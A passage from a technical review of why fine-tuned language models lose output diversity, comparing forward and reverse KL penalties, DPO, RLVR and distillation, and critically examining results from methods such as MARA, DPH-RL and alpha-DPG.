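| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The largest losses of diversity come from SFT, which minimises a forward KL. Forward KL makes a model cover its training data, but Think's data came from two related teachers and was narrow, so a model that covers it will also be narrow. The reinforcement learning stages had no KL penalty, yet Instruct's removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DPO is the only stage in the table whose loss derives from a reverse KL penalty, and it lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points.

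Comparing these released models is not a controlled experiment. For instance, Instruct's SFT starts from Think's SFT model, so its 38% loss of diversity reflects some recovery from a larger loss. All the models also ran at a sampling temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, which probably understates how varied the base model's outputs are.

Some of the loss in diversity is desirable, because wrong answers add variety too. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following format instructions, and 57–64% remained on maths. On two programming benchmarks, 38% and less than 10% remained. Lower diversity among correct answers also reduces the benefit of majority voting. Two models were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems, but one had twice the diversity among its correct answers. With a majority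 vote over 16 samples, that model gained 15% and the other gained 7%.

On math tasks, researchers often track Pass@k instead, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves every problem one time in ten has a Pass@1 of 10% and a Pass@256 of nearly 100%. If, after tuning, it always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, both figures become 70%.

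In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average Pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### The mode-seeking explanation

A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two separate peaks by minimizing reverse KL tends to cover only one of them. The usual explanation for lost diversity is that a policy trained with reverse KL should similarly settle on some of the good answers and drop the rest. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) connects falling Pass@k with the mode-seeking reverse KL on these grounds, and calls the neglect of other f-divergences a surprising oversight. Karouzos and colleagues also describe DPO as mode-seeking by construction.

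*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same penalty. It proves that the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be too small for the response ever to appear in a sample.

### A target that is already narrow

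*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* rejects the usual explanation that the reverse KL causes the loss of diversity, and attributes it to the target distribution instead. In its simulations, a single bell curve behaves as the textbook picture predicts, but a policy that can set each of 100 probabilities freely recovers a two-peaked target under either KL. So if a language model is flexible enough, its diversity depends on whether its target gives high probability to all the good responses. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that with common settings it does not.

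Tuned models lose diversity partly because the optimal policy exponentially magnifies small differences in reward when β is small. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common choice, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by more than 10^43. A learned reward model rarely gives two good responses the same score, so with a KL penalty this weak, the target distribution puts almost all its probability on whichever response scores highest.

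A larger β favours responses that were already common under the reference model. Two responses are equally likely under the target when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In one simulation, a common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and a rare one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95, so they are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy favoured the common response at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the rare response is about ten billion times more likely than the common one under the target, so the two are comparably likely only in a narrow range of β.

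When correct answers earn equal rewards, as in RLVR, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them, so it is exactly as diverse among correct answers as the reference model. It also moves probability from wrong answers to right ones on every prompt, so Pass@k should rise for every k. GX-Chen and colleagues treat the preserved odds as a second source of collapse, but the narrowing among correct answers that Karouzos and colleagues measured, and a fall in Pass@256, must have some further cause.

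Switching to a forward KL penalty does not turn training into a forward KL fit, which would require drawing samples from the target and running SFT on them. Doing this exactly is impractical, but some methods approximate it by filtering a model's own responses for high reward and training on the ones that pass.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that all good responses become equally likely under the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response. From the good responses in each training batch it picks an anchor z, the one with the highest probability under the reference model. Every good response y then receives the reward

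r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)],

while the others keep their original rewards. The logarithm cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor over y.

In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the anchor is the response with probability 0.29. The rare correct response, with probability 0.01, gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 × log 29 = 2.68. This changes the optimal policy's probabilities from 0.240, 0.735 and 0.025 to 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43. The bonus shrinks with β, and at β = 0.001 an extra reward of 0.0034 is enough to make the rare response as likely as the anchor.

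In the first experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the untuned model was more likely to write. With MARA, many runs ended with the model producing both numbers about equally often, and it still learned the required format.

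GX-Chen and colleagues ran a harder test using open-ended questions from real chats and a learned reward model. They compared MARA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and RLOO, two algorithms that compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
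| Untuned model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The clearest gain is in quality, as scored by a reward model not used in training. The evidence on diversity is weaker. The standard errors for the number of distinct kinds of answer are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a clear gain on that measure. Neither version improved embedding diversity over GRPO.

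In the last experiment, models that write chemical formulas searched for drug-like molecules. On one task, MARA found 6,834 molecules above a reward threshold, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. On another, it found 5,635, compared with 5,433. Broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

MARA's formula limits it in two ways. It can only raise the reward of responses that the policy samples. It also gives every text above the threshold the same target probability, so a clumsy correct answer is as likely as a clear one, and an idea that can be worded a thousand ways gets a thousand times the total probability of an idea with only one wording.

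### Average reward can narrow a policy without any KL

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the average reward itself. They analyse a policy that stores one adjustable number per outcome, converts these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, and follows the exact gradient of average reward in tiny steps. The logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

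π_i a_i − π_j a_j,

where a is an outcome's advantage over the policy's average reward. Because each advantage carries the outcome's own probability as a factor, the more common of two equally good outcomes gains faster and its lead widens.

In the three-response example, both correct responses start with an advantage of 0.7, so the logarithm of the odds between them initially grows at 0.29 × 0.7 − 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.196 per unit of training time. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the odds have risen from 29:1 to about 430:1, although both responses earn the same reward.

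Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty can only oppose it, which is too strong when correct answers earn equal rewards. The advantage of a correct answer shrinks along with the share of wrong ones, so the relative probabilities of the correct answers drift more slowly as training succeeds. Even a small KL penalty also changes the objective so that its only optimum keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. But the result does show how a policy can become very lopsided on the way to that optimum, and when β is zero, nothing in the objective corrects the imbalance.

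Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. This cancels the extra factor, and training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They estimate the probability from how often the outcome appears among the responses that GRPO samples for each prompt.

After inverse probability scaling divides the reward by π(y), the training signal is the sum over outcomes of r(y) times the gradient of log π(y). Up to a constant factor, this is the signal for minimising the forward KL from a target proportional to the reward. The scaling therefore changes both the target and the direction of the KL, so we can't tell from its success which of the two caused the loss of diversity.

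The gains were large on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known list of valid answers. Every run used a KL penalty. GRPO recovered 16% of the valid answers on causal puzzles, 32% on 3D reconstruction and 10% on Boolean puzzles, while the scaled version recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. The scaled version's results depend on group size, however, and with groups of four it recovered only 18% on the causal puzzles.

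The molecule results are harder to interpret. On one task, the standard method found one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations, but GX-Chen and colleagues report that it found 100 in about 1,400 evaluations on a task with the same name and threshold.

The method suits puzzles better than essays, because if every response in a group is unique, each has the same estimated probability and the scaling does nothing to favour rare ideas. A target proportional to reward can also give too little probability to the best outcome. If 1,000 outcomes each earn 0.1 and one earns 1, the best outcome gets only about 1% of the probability.

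### Pass-or-fail rewards and models that cannot fit the target

In RLVR, a natural target is the reference model with its wrong answers removed, but any language model's reverse KL to this target is infinite. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this makes the distance useless for comparing policies that sometimes err. It is infinite both for a policy that errs once in a million attempts and for one that errs every time.

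A KL penalty avoids the problem because its target, π*, still gives wrong answers some probability. For pass-or-fail rewards, β determines how much. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, β = 0.23 gives a target that is right 90% of the time. If the reference model is right half the time, β = 0.45 does the same. A β of 0.001 puts almost all the probability on correct answers.

That weight matters when the model cannot represent its target. Write μ for the share of a policy's answers that are correct. A policy π′ then scores better than π on the penalised objective if

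μ′ − μ > β [KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)].

When β is small, a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large increase in KL. A model can be correct almost every time by memorising one answer to a prompt, but to match the filtered reference model it must get the probabilities right wherever correct answers diverge. Dymetman therefore expects, but does not prove, that training will produce policies that repeat a few correct answers.

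A toy example small enough to calculate exactly supports this. The model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the untuned model is right about 35% of the time. The tuned model's only input is the previous token, so when it writes the third token it has no direct access to the first.

At β = 0.2, the tuned model gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. Its total variation distance from the filtered target reached about 0.67 at the smallest values of β, although the same kind of model can get within about 0.37 of that target.

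Forward KL avoids the collapse here, but the model that best fits the filtered target by this measure is right only 39% of the time, barely more than before tuning.

Dymetman also tried a model that conditions on both earlier tokens and can therefore represent the target exactly. Exact gradient ascent from the untuned model still collapsed when β was small, which Dymetman attributes to the steep pull towards correctness early in training. The calculation by Sinha and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. The reward term first makes the odds between correct answers more uneven. The penalty can restore the odds, but its pull on an answer is proportional to both β and the answer's current probability, so a rare answer recovers very slowly.

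### Telling the causes apart

A tuned model can lose diversity because the target is narrow, because the model cannot match a varied target and the divergence favours a narrow substitute, or because optimisation fails to find the best available policy. The textbook account of reverse KL applies only when the model cannot match its target. That case may be common, because according to Dymetman, some simple checks provably create targets that no standard language model can match.

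A tuned model can lose diversity even when it fits its target exactly, because the target itself may be narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a target made narrow by small reward differences, and the narrow SFT data behind the Think models has the same effect. Optimisation is the more likely cause when training stops early or β is zero. With β at zero, every way of dividing probability among correct answers scores the same, so the path of training determines which one the policy ends up with.

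The observations below would distinguish these causes in a task with a short list of correct answers.

| Cause | Odds between equally rewarded answers | Score on the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | same as in the reference model | the policy is at or near the best possible score |
| Reverse KL fit to an unreachable target | more lopsided than in the reference model | the narrow policy beats every varied policy the model can represent |
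| Incomplete optimisation, or β at zero | more lopsided than in the reference model | a varied policy the model can represent scores as well or better |

To get a varied policy for the comparison, one can sample from the reference model, discard the wrong answers and run SFT on the rest. If this policy beats the collapsed one on average reward minus the KL penalty, optimisation is at fault. If it scores worse, the result is less conclusive, because another varied policy might still beat the collapsed one.

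The runs in which a model had to write 1 or 2 suggest that optimisation contributed to the loss of diversity. Both numbers earned the same reward, so their proportions in the target distribution are the same as in the untuned model. The target therefore cannot explain why some models stopped writing 2, unless the untuned model almost never wrote it. MARA's success in this task does not show which cause was responsible, because a bonus for rare answers would counteract either a drift during training or a narrow target.

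Chen and colleagues offer further evidence about optimisation. If a problem has a true success rate of one in eight, its Pass@256 is already almost 100%, so more training on it can barely raise that figure but can still concentrate the policy. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the untuned model's. These updates could only lower the probability of wrong answers, since none of the attempts was correct. The more successes the training problems had, the more Pass@256 declined.

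However, their claim that a single success in eight attempts means a problem is nearly solved is too strong. If a problem's true success rate is one in a thousand, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will include a success, but its Pass@256 is only 23%.

Measuring Pass@k on the training problems would be a useful further test. With pass-or-fail rewards and a reverse KL penalty, the ideal policy is right more often than the reference model on every training problem, so that policy could not explain a fall in Pass@256 on those problems. The decline from 75.2% to 70.6% was measured on separate benchmarks, where it might also reflect poor generalisation.

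## Did other divergences preserve diversity when they were tried?

If reverse KL makes tuned models lose diversity, replacing it should help. Several teams have tried other divergences, and most report more varied output or more problems solved over many attempts. The cause of these gains is less clear, because the runs often differ in penalty strength or training data as well as in the divergence.

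### One target, four divergences

Go and colleagues held more constant than most later experiments did. They chose a target distribution p and trained the same starting model to fit it with forward KL, reverse KL, total variation or Jensen-Shannon. Their method, f-DPG, rests on the formula

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[f′(π/p) ∇ log π].

Minimizing the divergence follows the same gradient as reinforcement learning with a reward of −f′(π/p) for each text. The policy generates a batch of texts, and each gets this "pseudo-reward", which depends on the ratio of its current probability, π, to its target probability, p.

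In one group of tasks, a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters had to include a given word, one of four, in every text. The rarest, "Wikileaks", appears in about eight of every million texts from the untuned model. The target distribution gives zero probability to texts without the word and multiplies the probability of the others by 125,000. At the start of training, the pseudo-rewards are as follows.

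| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Text with the word | Text without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 125,000 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 11.0 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | ½ if p > π, otherwise −½ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) − 1 | 10.7 | −∞ |

Reverse KL cannot fit this target, so Go and colleagues tested it on a softer one that leaves some probability on texts without the word. With forward KL, most batches carry no signal, and an occasional text dominates its batch. Across the four words, models trained with forward KL ended further from the target than those trained with the other divergences, even when Go and colleagues measured the distance in forward KL. They attribute this to noise in forward KL's pseudo-rewards. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse.

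A sentiment task used the kind of target that RLHF implies. The reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text is positive, and β was 0.1, so the target weights each text by the tenth power of that probability. A text rated at 50% gets about a thousandth of the weight of one rated at 100%. Training with reverse KL, which here is the same as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, produced the most positive texts and the lowest entropy. It brought the model close to the target as measured by reverse KL, but not by the other three divergences. Training with any of those three reduced all four divergences from the target, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall.

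Reverse KL generally gave high scores and low diversity, forward KL gave the opposite, and Jensen-Shannon offered a good compromise on every task. The pattern held as model size rose from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These results are good evidence that the divergence itself can affect diversity, because the target and the starting model were the same in every run. On the word tasks, however, reverse KL lowered the entropy without significantly reducing the diversity of the sentences.

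Total variation made training noisy on a task that aimed to reduce religious bias. The starting model was already close to the target, and in that case total variation's pseudo-reward jumps between ½ and −½ over tiny differences in probability.

Go and colleagues also tested a policy that could match its target exactly, because the target was another pre-trained model with the same architecture. Under reverse KL, the policy's entropy still dropped sharply at first, but the policy then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This fits the view that reverse KL causes a lasting loss of diversity only when the model cannot represent its target. Forward KL still lagged and its pseudo-rewards were noisy, so limited model capacity does not explain its poor results.

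### Replacing the logarithm in DPO

f-DPG needs an explicit target and an estimate of the constant that makes it sum to one. f-DPO, the 2023 extension of DPO by Wang and colleagues, needs neither. It replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with f′:

−log σ(β f′(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β f′(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, and the ones cancel to give ordinary DPO.

The method requires f′ to be undefined at zero, as log u and −1/u are, so that every response keeps some probability. If a response's probability could drop to zero, the constraint that probabilities be nonnegative would add a term to its reward that would not cancel when two responses are compared. Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences between the two KLs also meet the condition, but total variation and chi-squared do not.

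The choice of f′ greatly changes how far the policy must move to fit the same preference. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 0.1, the two values of f′ must differ by 10. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability, ordinary DPO, which uses reverse KL, must cut the rejected one to about 1/22,000 of its reference probability. Forward KL requires a cut to only 1/11, while Jensen-Shannon requires a cut to about 1/44,000. On rejected responses, Jensen-Shannon therefore behaves much more like reverse KL than forward KL.

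Wang and colleagues report that other divergences allow different balances between reward and diversity. Changing β under reverse KL also shifts this balance, so their result alone does not show that the shape of the penalty matters. In this example, the same β also holds the policy much closer to the reference model under forward KL than under reverse KL. A test of the shape would compare the diversity of policies that earn the same reward.

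### Replaying problems that the model already solves

*The Choice of Divergence* attributes falling Pass@k in RLVR to reverse KL and proposes a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the starting model attempts each problem several times. In the main experiment, problems with at least six correct answers out of eight go into a "near-perfect" set, and the rest go into an exploration set. DPH-RL trains on the exploration set with the reward alone. On the near-perfect set, it ignores the reward and minimises a divergence from the starting model, using correct answers that the model wrote before training.

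With forward KL, this second part is supervised training on the model's own earlier outputs. The paper compares it to experience replay, a long-standing reinforcement learning technique for reusing old data.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a collection of questions about databases that the model answers by writing SQL queries. The tests used other Bird questions, a second SQL benchmark, Spider, and six maths benchmarks. DAPO in the table is a variant of GRPO that uses looser clipping and skips problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. α = 0 means reverse KL and α = 1 means forward KL.

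| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Maths, average Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.62 |
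| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.82 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

Reverse and forward KL perform equally well on Bird, the task the models trained on, both for single answers and for Pass@16. Forward KL does better on Spider and maths, which the models did not train on. Its advantage therefore looks more like protection against forgetting than greater diversity on Bird.

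The comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence, because the forward KL run split the problems into two sets and the reverse KL run did not. The forward KL run applied reinforcement learning only to the exploration set and replayed saved answers to the rest. According to the paper's list of configurations, the reverse KL run applied reinforcement learning to all the problems and replayed no saved answers. Either difference could help a model keep old skills, whatever the divergence.

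The reverse KL run uses the same clipping range and problem sampling as DAPO, so DAPO is the better baseline for judging the penalty's effect. Compared with DAPO, the reverse KL run scored 2.8 points higher in Pass@16 on Bird and 3.9 points higher on Spider, but 4.2 points lower on maths. The penalty therefore reduced the loss of Pass@k on both SQL benchmarks, although the paper says that it accelerates this loss.

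The three α runs are a cleaner test because they use the same split and penalty weight. Moving α from 0.2, near reverse KL, to 0.8, near forward KL, raised Pass@16 by 1.3 points on Bird and 3.5 on Spider. Maths scores showed no steady trend. Even at α = 0.2, the maths average was 9.5 points above the ordinary reverse KL run's, three quarters of the gap between that run and forward KL. Most of the gain on maths therefore probably came from the split and the replay. The maths averages also depend heavily on two competitions, which have 70 problems between them and account for about 60% of the gap.

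Even among the α runs, the pull from a given weight depends on α. Suppose training has reduced a saved answer to 1% of its original probability. By the paper's formulas, the force pulling it back is about 0.08 at α = 0.2, 0.49 at α = 0.8 and 1 with forward KL, in the same units. This stronger pull is how a divergence near forward KL protects forgotten answers, but a larger weight at α = 0.2 might give some of the same protection. The forward KL loss also keeps pushing a saved answer's probability up past its original value, while the α losses stop pushing there.

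The weight on the divergence term and the choice of replayed problems had effects as large as the choice of divergence, or larger. With Jensen-Shannon, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 increased Pass@16 from 68.1 to 72.4 on Bird and from 80.8 to 84.1 on Spider. At the larger weight, replaying only the 692 problems that the model had solved eight times out of eight raised the Spider score to 87.2, though this run also saved eight answers to each problem instead of one. Using every problem for both replay and reinforcement learning raised it to 90.3, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell from 62.8 to 57.4.

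A more direct test would apply reverse KL to the near-perfect problems and leave the exploration set unpenalised. The paper lists no such configuration.

Results on other models point the same way but have the same confound. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average Pass@k of 65.4 before tuning. After maths training, it scored 68.0 with a reverse KL penalty, 70.4 with DPH-RL using forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen-Shannon, so all three improved coverage. On a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, forward KL raised Pass@16 on Bird from 79.8 to 80.8 and Jensen-Shannon raised it to 81.9, while GRPO without a penalty lowered it to 78.8. That experiment had no reverse KL run.

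One small experiment measured variety directly, starting with a model that could solve SQL problems in five recognisable styles. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most of 32 sampled answers were in a single style, whereas forward KL preserved much more of the variety. As in the task of writing 1 or 2, a narrow target does not explain the collapse unless only one style gave correct answers. Replaying old answers would counteract the collapse whether it came from drift during training or from a limit of the model.

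### Precision and coverage on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues train every version of their method, α-DPG, on the same problems, so differences in data don't affect the comparison. The method uses a chosen α-divergence to fit a target distribution, which is the reference model with its incorrect proofs removed. They number the scale in the opposite direction from DPH-RL, so α = 0 is forward KL and values near 1 approach reverse KL.

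Each proof earns the pseudo-reward

min((p/π)^(1−α) − 1, 10),

where p is its target probability. A wrong proof has p = 0 and earns −1 for any α below 1. Now take a correct proof that the policy writes a hundred times less often than the target does. Before the limit of 10 applies, it earns 99 at α = 0, 9 at α = 0.5, 0.58 at α = 0.9 and 0.005 at α = 0.999. Low values of α reward the policy mainly for recovering neglected proofs. Near 1, all correct proofs earn almost the same, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

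The limit was added because training was unstable without it at α = 0.5 and below. With the limit, all proofs that the policy underweights by a factor of more than 11 earn the same pseudo-reward, so the run labelled α = 0 is not an exact forward KL fit. To find p, the method must estimate how often the reference model solves each problem. An estimate from four of the policy's own responses worked about as well as one from 128 responses sampled in advance from the reference model.

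Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Lean model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. They used Pass@1 to measure precision and Pass@256 to measure coverage.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, reverse KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
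| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Moving α-DPG towards reverse KL raises precision by about ten points and lowers coverage by about seven. The data, target and algorithm stay the same, so this is the strongest evidence among the RLVR experiments that the choice of divergence matters. Models whose proofs used a wider range of tactics (the commands that advance a Lean proof) and earlier theorems tended to have higher Pass@256 and lower Pass@1. On one problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

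The comparison with other methods gives less reason to abandon reverse KL. GRPO with a strong reverse KL penalty kept slightly more coverage than the untuned model had, and improved precision by 5.4 points. α-DPG at α = 0.25 was only 1.3 points more precise and solved three more of the 200 test problems. Both settings made few hard problems unsolvable, while GRPO without a penalty and α-DPG at α = 0.999 made many more unsolvable. At a precision of about 67%, the bonus for unlikely proofs did as well as α-DPG at α = 0.9.

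So a model can keep its coverage under a strong enough reverse KL penalty, but the experiment included only one such strength. Runs with β between 0 and 0.1 would show whether ordinary penalised training can match α-DPG at each level of precision.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. The strongly penalised GRPO run complicates this conclusion because it kept its coverage while using reverse KL to fit almost the same target as theirs. At β = 0.1, on a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, the run's target distribution gives a correct answer 99.96% of the time.

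But its Pass@1 was 60.7%, so it was probably still far from that target when training stopped after 200 steps. The α-DPG runs also aimed at a policy that is always correct, and none exceeded 73%. Imperfect generalisation from the training problems may explain part of the shortfall. Either way, the table compares policies partway to their targets, and the differences between them may come as much from the speed and direction of learning as from where each divergence would eventually lead. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest separating these effects by starting with a low α and raising it during training, but leave the experiment to future work. If the final policy kept more coverage than one trained at high α throughout, the path of training would matter.

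### Mathematics where reverse KL did better

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite ranking. The KL penalty in GRPO usually counts only each token's own departure from the reference model, although an early token also affects which tokens can follow. Their method, FRPO, sums log(π/π_ref) from each token to the end of the response and subtracts β times that sum from the token's advantage.

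They compared forward and reverse KL within this method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model they trained on about 12,000 maths problems. This table shows Pass@16 averaged over six maths benchmarks, for runs that used a KL estimate that is never negative. For the second row, they subtracted a rough average from the penalty to centre it.

| Version | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty as estimated | 47.8 | 52.4 |
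| Penalty with an average subtracted | 46.4 | 47.9 |

Reverse KL was ahead on five of the six benchmarks in the first row and on four in the second. All four tuned versions improved on the untuned model's average of 36.2. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

This comparison holds the algorithm and training problems fixed, and the two KLs penalise small departures equally at the same β. It is still weak evidence about the direction of the KL in general, because it covers one small model and the details of the estimate mattered as much as the direction. On one benchmark, MATH500, subtracting the average lowered Pass@16 for reverse KL from 84.8 to 68.3, while forward KL scored about 75 with or without the subtraction.

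The forward KL runs also may not have penalised forward KL. FRPO trains on text from the policy, but forward KL is an average over text from the reference model. The paper's theory includes a reweighted estimate that corrects for this, but its appendix lists simpler estimates that are valid only for text from the reference model. The simplest is log(π_ref/π), which averages to minus the reverse KL on the policy's text, so using it as a penalty would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

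The main experiments used only reverse KL, and its effect varied between models. On a 4-billion-parameter model, adding the usual reverse KL penalty to GRPO raised average Pass@16 from 59.1 to 68.3. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average from 64.6 to 61.8, while FRPO reached 72.6. Reverse KL may therefore help in one implementation even if it was harmful in another.

Whether forward or reverse KL works better may also depend on the task. In the chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, MARA did better with forward KL. Open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, so a more spread-out policy has a good chance of producing another one. A maths problem usually has a single correct result, and extra entropy raises Pass@16 only if it leads to solutions the model would otherwise miss.

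## What does the divergence change when a model learns from examples or from a teacher?

Supervised fine-tuning and distillation use no reward. The policy learns by matching a distribution q, which is either the source of the examples or a teacher model, so the divergence between the policy and q is the whole objective. The direction of the divergence clearly affects how widely the policy spreads its probability, but experimental results differ on which direction produces the better policy.

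### Learning from examples

SFT minimises the forward KL from the data distribution q to the policy. Other divergences are hard to use here because a dataset contains samples from q but not their probabilities. Reverse KL, for instance, needs log q for every token the policy might write.

Forward KL copes badly with faulty examples. The loss on a token is −log π, which has a slope of −1/π, so it is 500 times steeper at a probability of 0.001 than at 0.5. The model therefore has to give some probability to every example, however bad. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023), Ji, Ke and colleagues argued that a model trained this way also overestimates the probability of corrupted text. Their objective, TaiLr, approximates the total variation from the data by multiplying each token's loss by

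π / (γ + (1 − γ)π),

which training treats as a constant. With γ = 0, every token has a weight of 1 and the method is ordinary SFT. With γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.91 and a token with probability 0.001 has a weight of 0.01, so training mostly ignores examples that the model finds very unlikely.

Ji and colleagues reported better text on several generation tasks without a loss of diversity. However, the weight is the same for a corrupted token as for a correct one that the model has yet to learn, if the model gives them the same probability. If γ is 1, the best policy always produces the most common continuation. Total variation also counts every wrong token as equally wrong, and training objectives based on earth mover's distance are designed to change this.

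### Two separate choices in distillation

A teacher model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a developer can use any divergence to compare the student with the teacher at each position in a text. Either model can generate the text. A student trained only on the teacher's text doesn't learn how to continue after its own mistakes, which is the main argument for using text the student generates.

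Early work often chose the divergence and the source of the training text together. *MiniLLM* (2024), by Gu, Dong and colleagues, minimised the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole responses, because forward KL can make a small student assign too much probability to text that the teacher would rarely generate. Reverse KL over whole responses is an average over the student's responses, so training requires text generated by the student, while forward KL is an average over the teacher's responses and requires text from the teacher.

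*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced generalized knowledge distillation, which compares the student and teacher at each token. The method can use either forward or reverse KL with either student-written text or a fixed dataset. It can also mix the two sources of text, or use a generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence that interpolates between the two KL directions.

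Most implementations also treat the student's text as fixed when they compute the gradient, so training corrects each token for its own mismatch with the teacher but not for its effect on the rest of the response. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* notes that this biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy.

### Forward KL makes the student more uncertain than its teacher

Nicolas Zucchet and Scott Linderman, who wrote that paper, study the student's entropy, −Σ π log π, which is high when the student spreads its probability over many tokens. They prove that when training by forward KL has converged,

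H(π) = H(q) + KL(q‖π),

where each term is an average over the positions in the training text. The student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the divergence that training failed to remove.

The proof considers one simple change to the student. A language model gives each token a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so log π = z − log Z, where Z is the same for every token at a given position. Multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 makes the student more confident. The forward KL then changes at the rate

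Σ π z − Σ q z.

At convergence no small change can reduce the loss, so this rate must average zero. The student and the teacher therefore give z the same average value. They also give log π the same average value, because log π = z − log Z and log Z is constant at each position. The student's average of −log π is its entropy, and the teacher's is the cross-entropy −Σ q log π, so the student's entropy equals H(q) + KL(q‖π).

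The same identity holds for the two-peaked teacher from the textbook picture. Its entropy is 2.11 nats, and the wide bell curve that best fits it by forward KL has an entropy of 2.57 nats. The difference, 0.46 nats, is the forward KL.

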